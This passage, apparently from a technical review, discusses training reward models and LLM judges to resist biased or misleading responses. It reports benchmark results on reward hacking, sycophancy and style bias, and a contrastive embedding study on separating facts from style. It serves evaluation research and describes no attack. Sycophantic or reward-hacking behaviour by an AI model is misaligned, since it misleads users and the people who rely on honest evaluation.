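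On RewardHackBench, a second test of resistance to misleading responses, the three models trained on the biased pairs scored 3.1, 2.5 and 0.4 points higher than those trained on general data. The gains appeared in categories such as sycophancy and off-topic answers. There were none in the style category, where two of the three models did slightly worse than their controls.

He and colleagues' filter makes every biased pair one-sided, so these models could overshoot as well. Penalising some of the behaviours would be harmful. One of the paper's examples is a question about what accuracy to expect from a model whose results vary by about two percentage points between runs, and the unwanted behaviour is adding a confidence range to the answer. The range in the example is unsupported, but a judge that learned to penalise all such ranges would mark down honest answers to many similar questions.

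### Features outside the training set

Zhou and colleagues trained and tested their judges on the same list of biases. This gives their judges an advantage over the baseline trained on data from *OffsetBias* (2024), whose rejected responses look good but contain serious errors, and are based on a different list of biases. With hinge training, the OffsetBias data lowered BSR from 33.3% to 29.6% for Qwen and from 31.2% to 27.7% for Llama. Zhou and colleagues' own negatives, also with hinge training, lowered Qwen's BSR to 14.4%.

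The same OffsetBias data appear far more effective on EvalBiasBench, the test that accompanies them. Adding them to a generative Llama judge's training data raised its accuracy on that test from 66.3% to 85.0%. Each dataset does well on the benchmark built around its own biases, so the low BSR of Zhou and colleagues' judges may not extend to features absent from their training data.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that an earlier team had trained to spot four kinds of bias and give feedback to a generative judge. Results were mixed on three kinds of bias the detector had not been trained on. Across three judges, the feedback lowered accuracy in five of nine cases compared with ordinary prompting. All three judges did worse on formatting, by 1.2 to 2.6 points, but better on fabricated citations, by as much as 10.8 points. A similar test for scalar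 judges would leave some features out of the training negatives and test on them separately.

### Changed facts against changed wording

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested whether contrastive training can make a text-embedding model attend to facts and ignore style. Each example has an original text, a rewrite with the same facts in a different style, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium" in a sentence about charged particles. The model should embed the rewrite closer to the original than it embeds the near-copy.

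The loss is InfoNCE on cosine similarities with a temperature of 0.05. For each original, the rewrite is the positive. The negatives are an altered near-copy, carefully built to be hard, and about 30 mostly easy texts from the other examples in the batch.

Before training, the 80-million-parameter model ranked the altered near-copy above the true rewrite in 99.6% of test cases. After three passes through 66,610 examples, it still did so in 70.6%. The difference between their similarity scores (the true rewrite's minus the near-copy's) rose in 98.5% of cases, and its average went from −0.165 to +0.033. A developer who tracks only the average difference could therefore miss that the model still ranks the wrong text higher in most cases.

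The model could also succeed on these data without checking facts. The true rewrites average 574 words, while the originals and the near-copies average 116. Adeola found that longer rewrites had no advantage over shorter ones after training, so length itself is less of a concern. But nearly every true match is a wordy rewrite and every built negative is a near-copy, so the model could still have learned to recognise the style of the rewrites.

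Making the model less sensitive to style made it worse in other ways. On a separate dataset, the average similarity between versions of the same text in different styles rose from 0.79 to 0.96, but a measure of how reliably the model retrieved the right source fell from 98.8% to 88.4%. The correlation between its similarity scores and human ratings of whether summaries were faithful also fell, from 0.21 to 0.02. The true rewrites in training had kept every fact, and the model had apparently learned to treat any omission as an error.

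A scalar reward model has an easier task in one respect, since it doesn't have to compress the prompt and the response into separate vectors, but it could still develop a similar fault. If the chosen responses are always complete and the negatives often leave something out, the model may learn to give short answers lower scores even when they contain everything the user asked for.
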